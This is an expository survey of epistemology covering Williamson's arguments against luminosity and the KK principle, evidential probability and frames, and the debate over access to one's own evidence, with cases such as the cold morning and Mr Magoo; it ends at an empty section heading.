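# Anti-luminosity and uncertainty about what one's own evidence is

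## Evidence, evidential probability and whether we can tell what our evidence is

Many epistemologists hold that a person's evidence settles how confident she ought to be of a claim, and traditionally most of them also assumed that she can work out what her evidence is if she reflects carefully enough. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects this second idea. A condition is luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she can know that she is. Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, and that having a certain piece of evidence is no exception. If he is right, someone can reason without making a mistake and still be unsure how confident she should be.

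A weather forecaster who says that the chance of a storm tomorrow is 10% can be uncertain about more than the storm. She may be unsure of her own credence, that is, her actual degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps she said "10%" because it is a round number, but would bet as if the chance were 5%. She may be unsure what her evidence is, if she cannot tell whether she remembers a low pressure reading from this morning or only seems to. Even with every reading in front of her, she may doubt whether those readings support 10% or 20%. Tomorrow's weather will not settle which figure her evidence supports, since a storm and a calm day are each compatible with both.

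A person can be certain of their credence but uncertain whether their evidence supports it. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Kevin Dorst (2018) says he is 0.7 confident of a thesis he is defending and certain that this is his credence, but thinks his arguments might warrant only 0.6. He has higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which credences his evidence supports. A good track record would not remove it, because being right is different from having an opinion the evidence supports. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Dorst (2020) imagines a reader who trusts a textbook without knowing that it is full of fabrications. Her opinions are mostly false but perfectly rational. Someone who believes every prediction an apparent crackpot emails him is irrational, even if the crackpot turns out to see the future.

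### Evidential probability

The evidential probability of a claim is its probability given a person's total evidence. To compute it, one starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possibilities before the evidence comes in. One then discards the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The evidential probability of *p* on total evidence *e* is therefore Prior(*p* and *e*) / Prior(*e*). A person's credence can differ from this value, as when a forecaster who overlooks half her readings has a credence of 0.1 in a storm whose evidential probability is 0.3.

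A puzzle in Williamson's *E = K, but what about R?* shows why the word "total" matters. A machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. One piece of evidence is that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. On that evidence alone, the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. Another piece of evidence is that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, which alone also gives 25/26. Together they entail that the number is 50, so the probability that it is odd is 0. A person who misses even one item of her evidence can therefore be badly wrong about what her total evidence supports.

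Nothing so far fixes what counts as evidence. Williamson's models assume E=K, the thesis that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. His case for it is that evidence has to rule out the hypotheses inconsistent with it, which falsehoods cannot be trusted to do, and that the truths a person has available for this job are the ones she knows. (True evidence can still mislead: when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, real fingerprints can make her guilt highly probable.)

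Rejecting E=K avoids few of these results. Improbable knowing depends on it most. In such cases, a person knows a claim although it is very improbable on her own evidence that she knows it, and Williamson derives this by treating the same claims as her knowledge and her evidence. Even this result has a counterpart that survives without E=K, because Williamson, in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, recasts his argument in probabilistic terms so that nobody can dismiss it as an oddity of the everyday concept of knowledge. The results about akrasia, deference to one's evidence and the value of free evidence require even less. Dorst's versions in *Evidence* assume only that evidence, whatever it is, determines which opinions a person should have.

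### Frames

Philosophers build small models called frames to check whether a description of someone's evidence is consistent. Frames descend from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge. A frame starts with a set of worlds, which are possible situations that the modeller describes in only as much detail as the problem needs. A claim is the set of worlds where it is true, so "there will be a storm" is the set of all worlds with a storm. One claim entails another when every world in the first set is also in the second.

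For each world *w*, R(*w*) is the set of worlds that the person's evidence leaves open when she is in *w*. A claim is part of her evidence in *w* if it is true in every world in R(*w*). Given that all evidence is true, her evidence never excludes the world she is actually in, so *w* always belongs to R(*w*).

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) gives a toy example with three worlds in a row, which can be thought of as three places where a person might be standing. Each has the same prior probability. At either end, her evidence rules out only the opposite end, and in the middle it rules out nothing.

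| Where she is | What her evidence leaves open | Evidential probability that she is not at the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | left, middle | 1 |
| Middle | left, middle, right | 2/3 |
| Right | middle, right | 1/2 |

The claim "the evidential probability that I am not at the right is 1" is about her evidence itself. According to the table, it is true only at the left. Like any other claim, it is a set of worlds, in this case the set containing just the left-hand place, so it has its own evidential probability. When she is at the left, her evidence leaves open two equally probable places, and the claim is true in one of them. Its probability is therefore 1/2, even though her evidence makes it certain that she is not at the right.

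This result requires no special rule about probabilities of probabilities. Williamson compares it to applying a function twice: once *f* is defined for all numbers, *f*(*f*(*x*)) needs no further definition. He does accept one large idealisation. Because claims are sets of worlds, a person in a frame knows every logical consequence of what she knows, and real people do not. He regards this as harmless here because "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". That seems right for his purposes, since if a perfect logician can fail to tell what her evidence is, making logical mistakes is unlikely to help her.

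These frames have a single prior, so all of a person's uncertainty about her evidential probabilities comes from uncertainty about which evidence she has. Dorst also uses more general frames that assign a probability distribution to each world directly. In one of his models, someone hears an argument for a universal basic income. She should be 80% confident that the argument is good if it is good, but only 60% confident that it is bad if it is bad, because the bad arguments that circulate tend to be the ones that seem good. Both possibilities remain open to her in either case, and no single prior could yield both figures from the same open possibilities. Even if she has every word of the argument in front of her, she cannot tell how much support it deserves.

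### Positive and negative access

The idea that people can tell what their evidence is divides into two principles, which the philosopher Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, states separately:

- Positive access: if a claim is part of one's evidence, one's evidence entails that it is.
- Negative access: if a claim is not part of one's evidence, one's evidence entails that it is not.

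Evidence that satisfies both principles is transparent. In a frame where all evidence is true, transparency divides the worlds into non-overlapping groups, and a person's evidence in any world leaves open exactly the worlds in that world's group. With the prior fixed, she is then certain of the value of each of her evidential probabilities. The example of three places in a row violates both principles. At the left, "I am not at the right" is part of her evidence, but her evidence leaves open the middle, where the claim would not be part of it. In the middle, the claim is not part of her evidence, but her evidence leaves open the left, where it would be.

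A less artificial case challenges only negative access. Someone looks at a wall that appears red, and already knows that it is either red and in ordinary light or white and under a red lamp. In the good case the wall is red, she sees that it is, and "the wall is red" becomes part of her evidence. In the bad case the wall is white, so "the wall is red" is false and cannot be part of her evidence. She is left with the fact that the wall appears red, which is compatible with both cases.

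```
      ↻                              ↻
  BAD CASE  ------------------->  GOOD CASE
  white wall, red lamp            red wall
```

An arrow runs from one case to another when a person's evidence in the first case doesn't rule out the second. Each case has a loop because her evidence never rules out the case she is in. The long arrow runs only from the bad case to the good case, because she can't rule out the good case when she is in the bad one, but she can rule out the bad case when she is in the good one.

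Negative access fails in the bad case. "The wall is red" is not part of her evidence there, but her evidence does not rule out the good case, in which it would be. If negative access held, her evidence would entail that it did not include "the wall is red". Since it would include that claim if the wall were red, she could deduce that the wall is white and only looks red because of the lamp. But she cannot find that out from where she stands. Positive access holds in both cases, because in the good case her evidence excludes everything except the good case.

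Salow's *Elusive Externalism* assigns probabilities to the example, assuming that the red appearance supports the claim that the wall is red to degree 0.9. The evidential probability that the wall is red is then 1 in the good case and 0.9 in the bad case. A person in the bad case therefore has evidence that gives probability 0.9 to the claim that her evidence makes it certain that the wall is red, and 0.1 to the claim that her evidence supports this only to degree 0.9. Her evidence supports 0.9 confidence that the wall is red, but it also supports expecting that the degree of confidence it supports is higher. This is why the example appears in arguments about epistemic akrasia, which is holding opinions that conflict with one's own view of what one's evidence supports.

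### The dispute over access

Whether to describe the wall this way depends on a wider disagreement about what evidence is. Fratantonio (2019), in *Evidential Internalism and Evidential Externalism*, introduces it with two people whose inner lives match exactly. Each seems to see two bananas in a bowl and believes they are there, but one is looking at real bananas and the other is a brain in a vat. Internalists about evidence hold that the two have the same evidence, because evidence depends only on mental states that a person could be in whatever her surroundings were like. Externalists hold that surroundings can affect what evidence a person has. E=K is one of several externalist views. Another counts as evidence whatever a reliable process justifies someone in believing, so it allows false evidence.

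Internalism and transparency are different theses, but Fratantonio and McGlynn, in *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, lay out an argument that connects them. Suppose that externalism is true and evidence is transparent. Then a brain in a vat could notice that its evidence does not include the presence of bananas, reason that it would if it were perceiving normally, and conclude that it is in a vat. No brain in a vat can do that, so one of the two suppositions must be false. The argument does not settle which. Internalists keep transparency and reject externalism, whereas externalists use the same reasoning to reject transparency.

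People want to keep the claim that we can always tell what our evidence is because they think rules for belief should be rules one can follow. "Proportion your confidence to your evidence" looks like poor advice to someone who cannot tell what her evidence is. There is also a worry about fairness, which Dorst states on the internalist's behalf. Failing to meet a requirement is grounds for criticism, and it seems wrong to criticise someone for breaking a requirement she could not tell she was under.

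Externalists answer that negative access would leave people with almost no evidence. Nearly every source of information, from eyesight to testimony, sometimes delivers a falsehood without warning. As Salow explains, the falsehood is then not part of the person's evidence, and she has no reason to suspect that it is missing. A defender of negative access would have to say that the source doesn't supply such evidence even when conditions are good, unless she knew beforehand that they were. If the same held for every fallible source, the forecaster's evidence would not include her pressure readings, only the fact that she seems to have taken some.

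This argument is hard to resist without giving up a great deal, as Salow's own attempt shows. In his paper on fishing for compliments, he defends both access principles by arguing that without them a person could rig an inquiry in favour of a conclusion she would like to believe. He infers that looking at the wall never gives us more evidence than the fact that it appears red. Salow concedes that how we can accept this without becoming sceptics is a deep puzzle, which he cannot resolve in that paper.

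Negative access can fail even without error. Williamson describes an animal that constantly gains knowledge through several senses. To learn that it does *not* know some claim, the animal would have to survey everything it knows and register that the claim is absent, perhaps by waiting a few minutes for a signal of recognition that never comes. While it waits, it does not yet know that it lacks this knowledge.

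Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, suspects that we can learn little about ideal rationality from such cases. Someone in the bad case will presumably be just as certain that the wall is red as she would be in the good case, although her evidence is weaker, so her beliefs do not track her evidence. If that holds generally, a perfectly rational thinker who knew herself to be one would never lack access to her evidence. He grants that his argument is not conclusive, since one could insist that the person's beliefs do differ between the two cases and that she cannot tell what she believes. Even if he is right, human forecasters are not such thinkers, and a norm for them has to be usable even when they cannot fully tell what their evidence is.

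The case against positive access is harder to make. The red wall example doesn't count against positive access, and Salow thinks an externalist might well keep it while giving up negative access. The main arguments against positive access rely on the limits of people's ability to tell things apart.

Williamson replies that internalists also cannot meet the demand that rules be followable, even if they limit a person's evidence to what she currently introspects. He finds his own inner life fleeting and elusive, and generally harder to assess than the furniture around him. An internalist who relies on the demand therefore needs some range of facts, presumably about how things seem or feel, that a person can always recognise when they obtain.

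## Luminosity and Williamson's argument against it

The best candidates for luminosity are facts about a person's own mind. It is natural to think that anyone who is in pain, feels cold or seems to see a red wall can know it by paying attention, whereas someone with high blood pressure may be unable to find out by reflection. Williamson first published his general argument against this picture in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), where he describes a constant temptation in philosophy to believe in a realm where nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought that one's own mind was such a realm, and Wittgenstein extended the realm to everything that interests philosophers.

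If feeling cold is luminous, then in every possible case in which a person feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does. The phrase "in a position to" allows for people who are distracted and have not considered the matter. Williamson holds that if someone is in a position to know a claim, and has done everything she is in a position to do to decide whether it is true, then she knows it. Luminosity concerns only the cases in which a person does feel cold, so feeling cold could be luminous even if some people who do not feel cold mistakenly believe that they do.

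Other conditions seem luminous to many philosophers. *Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) lists believing something, meaning the same thing by two words, having a certain claim in one's evidence, and its being rational for one to believe something. Williamson denies that any of them is luminous.

### The cold morning

In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson describes someone who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so she knows that she does whenever she is in a position to know it. She warms up so gradually that she is not aware of any change from one millisecond to the next. If dawn is at six, the morning contains 21.6 million of these steps. Consider four claims about it:

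1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, then she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, then she feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

These cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn by (3), so by (1) she knows at dawn that she feels cold, and by (2) she feels cold a millisecond later. By (1) she then knows that she feels cold, so by (2) she still feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating this reasoning 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts (4).

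Since (3) and (4) merely describe her morning, either (1) or (2) is false. Williamson keeps (2) and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. This conclusion requires only one moment at which she feels cold without being able to know it, and by (2) the last moment at which she feels cold is such a moment. She may have known for hours before then that she was cold.

Someone might object that nobody can decide how she feels within a millisecond. Berker points out that we can avoid this problem by having her warm up in tiny steps over a longer time, with a pause after each step for her to reflect.

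### From safety to a margin for error

Williamson defends the second claim by appealing to safety, the requirement that a belief can count as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, illustrates safety with someone who looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put a screen outside that projects an image of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would still have believed it if the rain had just stopped.

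Suppose the woman on the cold morning still believes she feels cold a millisecond after the feeling has ended. This false belief is so similar to the true belief she had a millisecond before that the earlier belief was not safe. But her belief might end at exactly the same moment as the feeling, and then she has no nearby false belief for safety to rule out. In his blog post *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006), Schwarz concludes that Williamson needs the further principle that someone who knows a claim also believes it truly in every nearby case. He finds this principle unconvincing and would often give it up rather than give up luminosity.

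Srinivasan fills the gap with an assumption about what could easily have happened. If the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, then there is a very similar possible situation in which she feels exactly as she actually will a millisecond later and still believes that she feels cold. If she will in fact have stopped feeling cold by then, her belief in that possible situation is false. Her actual belief could therefore easily have been false, even if she happened to drop it just in time, so it was not knowledge. This assumption is weaker than saying that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she also believes it at the next. That would be too strong, because repeating the step would have her believing at noon that she feels cold.

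Her assumption rests on the empirical claim that when creatures like us believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. Williamson speaks instead of our limited powers of discrimination, which a critic can dismiss as a restatement of his conclusion. Srinivasan thinks the claim about dispositions is harder to reject. She grants that there could be creatures whose confidence jumped at exactly the right moment, and that feeling cold would be luminous for them, but she is concerned with whether we are such creatures.

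Cohen objects that this reasoning is circular. To judge that two moments are similar enough to matter, we may already have to judge that an error at one would prevent knowledge at the other. Srinivasan accepts that these judgements depend on each other, but replies that this is a problem only for someone who was already willing to deny that the two moments are very similar. Her reply seems fair, because although a defender of luminosity can consistently deny the similarity, it is hard to see why anyone would do so except to save luminosity.

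### Whether the argument is a sorites paradox

An argument with so many tiny steps looks like a sorites paradox. In the classic example, removing one hair never makes someone bald, so a man who loses all his hair one strand at a time never becomes bald. The premise seems true only because "bald" is vague. The corresponding premise about the cold morning would be that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next.

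Williamson's margin premise differs from this one because it starts from the stronger assumption that she *knows* she feels cold. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) explains that we therefore cannot chain its instances together by themselves. The premise implies that if she knows at dawn that she feels cold, she feels cold a millisecond later. It does not imply that she knows this, so we cannot take the next step without assuming luminosity.

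We can also test the premises by making "cold" precise. If a premise loses its support once its vague words have sharp boundaries, it probably seemed true only because of their vagueness. Suppose we could measure how cold she feels, and stipulate that she counts as feeling cold at 100 units or more. The sorites premise is then false, because she feels cold at 100 units but not at slightly less. But the margin premise is still supported, because when she is at exactly 100 units, she could easily have the same belief at slightly less, where it would be false. So she still does not know that she has reached the threshold.

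Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, notes that some theories of vagueness avoid the contradiction by rejecting classical logic, and Kit Fine applies his own theory of vagueness to both Williamson's argument and the sorites. Sharpening the boundary of feeling cold also helps here, because such theories give no obvious way out once the boundary is sharp. A defender of luminosity could still answer that only the ordinary, vague condition of feeling cold ever seemed luminous.

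Vagueness also raises a question about safety. Perhaps there is a stretch of the morning when it is neither true nor false that she feels cold. Vogel, another critic whom Srinivasan discusses, holds that knowledge requires only that no nearby belief be false, so a nearby belief that is neither true nor false would not prevent knowledge. He imagines a baseball umpire who is right about every clear pitch but sometimes calls a ball when the pitch is too close to call even on replay. Vogel thinks the umpire still knows in the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, because she thinks knowledge also excludes nearby beliefs that are neither true nor false, and she uses another of Vogel's examples against him. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline ones. Someone who believes that the next chip will be red does not know this, even if she is right. The urn example makes Srinivasan's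 stricter rule look better, although intuitions about the umpire are less clear.

Berker suspects that Srinivasan's kind of assumption has a hidden sorites of its own. If at each step there is a similar possible situation in which the woman still believes that she feels cold, then repeated steps lead to a possible situation in which she feels extremely hot but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a person is possible. Srinivasan replies that this situation would be very different from the actual morning, because many small differences can add up to a large one. The person in it might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or have a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own feelings. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, also warns that defences which carry beliefs or dispositions from one case to the next risk a sorites. Srinivasan's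 argument needs only a single step from the last moment of feeling cold.

### Feelings that are tied to beliefs

The more serious objection concerns that single step. Berker considers a constitutive connection between feeling cold and believing that one does, meaning one that is part of what it is to be in these states. On one version, a person who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she feels cold only if she does. This version rules out the situation Srinivasan needs, in which the woman attends carefully, has stopped feeling cold and still believes that she feels cold.

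The same response would be implausible for a condition such as the temperature outside being below some value. If someone's belief about the temperature changed at exactly the right instant, that would be luck. Defenders of luminosity think that the match between feelings and beliefs about them is not luck, because they do not think of introspection as observing feelings from a distance. Berker objects that Williamson cannot rule out such a tight connection without argument, though Berker does not try to prove that it exists.

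Weatherson describes how such a connection could work. In his example, Mr Davis warms up in a sunny apartment, and the brain state that is his feeling cold is also his belief that he feels cold. Weatherson uses the example to distinguish two versions of safety. The first requires the content of a belief to be true in all similar situations. The second requires the belief itself to be true in all similar situations, even if its content would have been different. If Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, the first version cannot explain why he lacks knowledge, since the sum is the same in every situation. The second can, because the same brain state could easily have been the belief that the answer is 338.

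On the second version, Mr Davis can know that he feels cold until the last moment he does. A millisecond later, the brain state that was his belief has either gone or become a true belief that he does not feel cold, so it is never a false belief. Weatherson concludes that Williamson's margin premise relies on the wrong version of safety.

Srinivasan agrees that the first version is too strong, and her own argument does not use it. She also accepts that her argument from dispositions fails if feelings and beliefs are tied together in this way. For that case she turns to Williamson's second defence, which replaces outright belief with degrees of confidence. On this defence, someone knows a claim only if it is also true in every similar situation in which she is at most slightly less confident of it. By "confidence" Williamson means how far a person relies on a claim as a premise when deciding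 what to do. He distinguishes this from her willingness to bet on it.

Suppose that the woman's belief and her feeling end at the same moment. A millisecond later she no longer believes that she feels cold, but she is still almost as confident of it as before. She is now confident of something false, so her last true belief is not knowledge. Weatherson objects that Mr Davis's confidence need not fall gradually, but Williamson needs only a possible morning on which a normal person's confidence falls gradually.

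Berker attacks the confidence requirement with an example that uses an imaginary unit for feelings of cold, the freezon. A person goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon while her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. She believes that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, and she does feel cold when she is above 30 freezons, so the belief and the feeling end together. The requirement implies that her last belief is not knowledge. Berker finds this absurd, since the person's beliefs seem as reliable as they could be.

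Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. When a glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, so he is a poor judge even though his confidence tracks the water level exactly. Henrietta is a much better judge. As a full glass drains, her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near 0 until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. Just before that, she is 79% confident of something false. Srinivasan argues that she would have some tendency to act on that falsehood, and that this undermines her claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

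Berker replies that only a sudden jump in confidence could satisfy such a demanding rule. A warning light that turns red above a certain temperature cannot change colour instantly, but we would still call a good one reliable. He fears that requiring perfect reliability leads to scepticism. Srinivasan points out that even Henry can know some of the time that a glass is at least half full, and that ordinary people, who judge better than he does, can know much of the time which conditions they are in. Her reply answers the worry about scepticism, but it does not show that the light is unreliable at the threshold itself, which is the case the argument depends on.

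The confidence version is therefore less secure than the version for outright belief. In *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, Smith accepts that the argument works but suspects that the confidence requirement is a mistake. Goldstein and Waxman observe in *Losing confidence in luminosity* that philosophers have said relatively little about what the relevant kind of confidence is. Vanrie (2020) goes further in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, arguing that nobody, including Srinivasan, has yet given a successful version of the argument.

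Some philosophers of mind hold that knowing one's own feelings is not an achievement, and so does not have to meet requirements such as safety. Srinivasan does not refute this view, but she notes that it defends luminosity by treating self-knowledge as unlike any other knowledge.

### Having justification that one cannot use

Berker thinks that even if Williamson is right about knowledge, people might always be able to have justified beliefs about how they feel. He calls a condition lustrous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to believe justifiably that it does. The safety requirement does not apply to justified beliefs, because they can be false. In the first few milliseconds after the woman stops feeling cold, she may still be justified in believing that she feels cold.

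Smithies argues that this is not enough to save transparency, which also requires her to be able to tell when she does *not* feel cold. Suppose that she can always justifiably believe whichever is true. Then she can never be justified in a mistaken belief about whether she feels cold, since she would also be justified in believing the truth, and so in believing a contradiction. The fact that she feels cold is all that justifies her belief that she does. Smithies holds that a justified belief must be sensitive to whatever justifies it, so she must not be similarly confident that she feels cold in close cases where she does not. Justified belief therefore requires a margin for error too.

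Smithies's own defence distinguishes two senses of being in a position to know. An epistemic position to know depends on what someone's evidence supports, and a doxastic position also requires the ability to form beliefs accordingly. For example, someone sees the shade red-48 but would confuse it with red-47 or red-49 if asked to name it. Smithies thinks that her experience gives her justification to believe that she is experiencing red-48, although she cannot base a reliable belief on it. So he says that she is in an epistemic but not a doxastic position to know which shade she is experiencing. Similarly, two neighbouring moments on the cold morning may be alike in what the woman is disposed to believe and yet differ sharply in what her evidence supports. On this view, Williamson's argument shows only that she is sometimes unable to use her evidence.

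An externalist could try to borrow this defence and say that a person who looks at a white wall under a red lamp has evidence that she is in the bad case but cannot use it. Smithies replies that seeing that a wall is red, unlike seeming to see it, requires the right causes, and that something could interfere with those causes without leaving any trace she could detect. Even if this answer succeeds, his defence does little to help internalists who want rules that people can follow, because at the last moment of feeling cold, the woman has justification for a belief but cannot base the belief on that justification in the right way.

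### Justification as a kind of ignorance

Sven Rosenkranz, in *Justification as Ignorance* (2021), tries to save the claim that justification is luminous. He proposes that a person has justification for a claim exactly when she is in no position to know that she is in no position to know it. Someone who parked her car fifteen minutes ago has justification, in this sense, for thinking that it is still there. Smith describes how she could gradually lose this justification. A car approaches from a distance, and she recognises first the colour, then the make, the bumper stickers and the licence plate. Eventually it is obvious that the car is either hers or a near-perfect copy, and she knows that she is in no position to know that hers is still parked.

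Smith explains why Williamson's usual argument fails here. At the first moment at which she has lost her justification, she is by definition in a position to know that she cannot know where her car is. She has been doing everything she can to settle the matter, so she does know this. She therefore cannot also believe that she still has justification, because she would then believe that she is not in a position to know something she knows. So she has no false belief at that moment that would make her last true belief that she has justification unsafe.

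Smith notes that the same reasoning would protect the condition of not being in a position to know some claim, which Rosenkranz agrees is not luminous. He then repairs the argument by considering how easily a person might fail to believe something. If her beliefs are not perfectly attuned to tiny changes, then whenever she stops believing something, she could easily have stopped a moment earlier. Now consider the first moment at which she lacks justification. If she does not believe then that she has it, there is a very similar possible situation, a moment earlier, in which she has justification but does not believe that she does. In that situation she has done everything she can to find out and still does not know, so she is not in a position to know. If she does believe at that first moment that she has justification, her previous belief was unsafe in the ordinary way. Either way, justification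 is not luminous. Rosenkranz could try to argue that nobody who had justification and had done everything to find out could fail to believe that she had it, but this would need much more controversial assumptions.

### What escapes the argument

Williamson's argument requires a gradual series of cases that begins where a condition obtains and ends where it does not. No such series exists for conditions that obtain in every case or in none. The argument also does not apply directly to eternal conditions, which always obtain if they ever do, but Williamson sketches another argument that they are not luminous. He calls any remaining luminous conditions "curiosities".

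Some philosophers respond by restricting what a person can always know. Perhaps anyone who feels *intensely* cold can know that she feels cold. This is consistent with Williamson's argument, but it does not make feeling cold or feeling intensely cold luminous. Feeling intensely cold also has a boundary, and near it a person may be unable to tell whether she feels intensely cold.

Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, objects that the argument concerns mental states, whereas some of the best candidates for luminosity are events and processes such as judging and deliberating. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) defends the luminosity of belief, while accepting that Williamson may be right about knowledge. It argues that if he relies on degrees of confidence, as Srinivasan does, a defender of luminosity can propose a constitutive connection between confidence and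 belief. Plausible accounts of how we form beliefs about our own beliefs could then block the argument in the case of belief.

The condition of having a given body of evidence does not escape the argument in any of these ways, at least if evidence is what one knows. Suppose a forecaster watches a distant weather vane as dusk falls. At first she can see that it points west, so this is part of her evidence. By nightfall she can no longer tell. At the last moment when "the vane points west" is part of her evidence, she could easily have believed that it was still part of her evidence a millisecond later, when it no longer was. So at that last moment she does not know that it is part of her evidence. In a frame, this is a failure of positive access.

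Weatherson's defence of feelings does not help here, as he acknowledges. The state of knowing something is not also a belief that one knows it, and he accepts Williamson's argument for such states. He grants that his defence saves only a small range of states. An internalist who limits evidence to how things appear could still use it, provided that appearances are tied to beliefs about them. Without such a tie, appearances face the same argument, because they can fade gradually.

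Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, applies the result to the internalist demand for rules that people can follow. If almost no condition is luminous, no interesting norm lets people always tell whether they are complying with it, so the demand gives no reason to prefer internalist norms. This argument leaves open whether someone deserves blame for breaking a norm when she could not tell that she was breaking it. Williamson also recalls that he first used margins for error in his 1992 article "Inexact Knowledge", to argue against the narrower claim that knowing something is a luminous condition. This claim is the KK principle, that whoever knows a claim is in a position to know that she knows it.

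## Knowing without knowing that one knows

Logicians write K for "she knows that". In its strong form, the KK principle holds that whoever knows a claim also knows that she knows it. Das and Salow report in *Transparency and the KK Principle* that Hintikka found this form in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza.

The strong form of KK has trivial counterexamples. A person can know a claim without ever having wondered whether she knows it, and she then has no belief about her knowledge. In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne add people who reject the principle. One of them, Doubting Dudley, sincerely says that he knows he has hands but lacks the hundredth level of knowledge, where each level after the first is knowing that one has the level before. Since he believes that he lacks the hundredth level, he does not know that he has it. But the strong form implies that anyone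 who knows that he has hands has every level.

Most defenders therefore claim only that someone who knows something is *in a position to* know that she knows it. They can say that Dudley is in such a position but that his theory keeps him from knowing that he knows. The serious question is whether someone can know something, believe that she knows it, think about it as carefully as possible, and still not be in a position to know that she knows it.

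In a familiar example, an examinee thinks he is guessing the answers to questions about English history, but he gets them right because he once had lessons on the subject, which he has completely forgotten. Many externalists say that he knows the answers without being in a position to know that he does. But an internalist can deny that he knows them, so Williamson looks for an argument that does not depend on the externalists' verdict.

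### Mr Magoo and the tree

In chapter 5 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson describes Mr Magoo, who looks out of his window at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is not 60 inches tall and not 6,000, but he can't judge its height to the nearest inch, and he has no other source of information. He also knows how limited his eyesight is. Suppose that he has drawn every conclusion he can about the tree, so that he knows whatever he is in a position to know about it. Consider four assumptions:

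1. Known margin: for every whole number *i*, Magoo knows that if the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not *i* inches tall.
2. Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
3. KK: if Magoo knows something about the tree, he knows that he knows it.
4. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.

By (4) and (3), Magoo knows that he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By (1), he also knows that if it were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it is not 0 inches tall. By (2), he can conclude from these two facts that the tree is not 1 inch tall. By (3), he knows that he knows this too, so he can rule out 2 inches in the same way. After 666 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is impossible, because it is 666 inches tall and nobody can know a falsehood.

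Williamson gives up KK. He defends (1) by pointing out that anyone who could tell by looking that a tree was not *i* inches tall, when it was *i* + 1, would have much better eyesight than Magoo. If (2) were false, Magoo could reason perfectly from what he knows and still not know the conclusion. Without KK the reasoning soon stops, because Magoo must know that he knows his last conclusion before he can rule out the next height.

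Das and Salow give a simpler version that doesn't need a long chain. Magoo is judging the heights of randomly selected trees, and whenever he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. If a tree is 100 inches tall, the most he can know is that it is at least 95. If it were 98 inches tall, the most he could know is that it is at least 93, but he might still believe, falsely, that he knew it to be at least 95. So when the tree is 100 inches tall, he knows that it is at least 95, but his belief that he knows this is not safe. For him to know that he knows it, the tree would have to be 105 inches tall, and each further level of knowledge would require another 5 inches.

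Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that the original argument fails to distinguish perceptual from non-perceptual knowledge. They think that KK and the margin for error are compatible if each applies to the right kind of knowledge. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo’s Mistake*, explain how a similar distinction blocks the argument. Magoo knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall, and infers that it is not 4. The margin premise describes the limits of his eyesight, so it applies only to what he knows by looking. Since he knows only by inference that the tree is not 4 inches tall, he cannot use the premise again to rule out 5. If the premise covered every kind of knowledge, it would be false, because Magoo could learn the tree's height more precisely by measuring it.

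Williamson could widen the premise to cover anything Magoo knows by looking or by reflecting on what he sees. Sharon and Spectre call this artificial, because we can learn nothing about the limits of his inferences from the limits of his eyesight. But reflection gives him no new information about the tree, and it would be surprising if thinking about his poor eyesight made his estimate more precise. The distinction also does not answer the simpler version of the argument, which has no chain to interrupt. As Das and Salow read them, Dokic and Égré hold that reflective knowledge of one's own knowledge needs no margin for error. The dispute is then about whether a belief that one knows something must be safe in the same way as a belief about a tree.

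Some critics question the margin itself. De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, point out that a scientist reports a measurement as a range, such as *n* plus or minus *j*, and argue that the chain breaks once each claim about what she knows includes its range. This does not affect the simpler version either, since "at least 95 inches" is already a range. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the argument for a margin fails when the quantity has the same value in every close case. If the tree could not easily have been any other height, there is no nearby shorter tree for Magoo to be wrong about. Her objection shows that inexact knowledge does not always need a margin of this kind, but one case that does need it is enough to refute KK, and the case of the randomly selected trees does.

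### KK in frames

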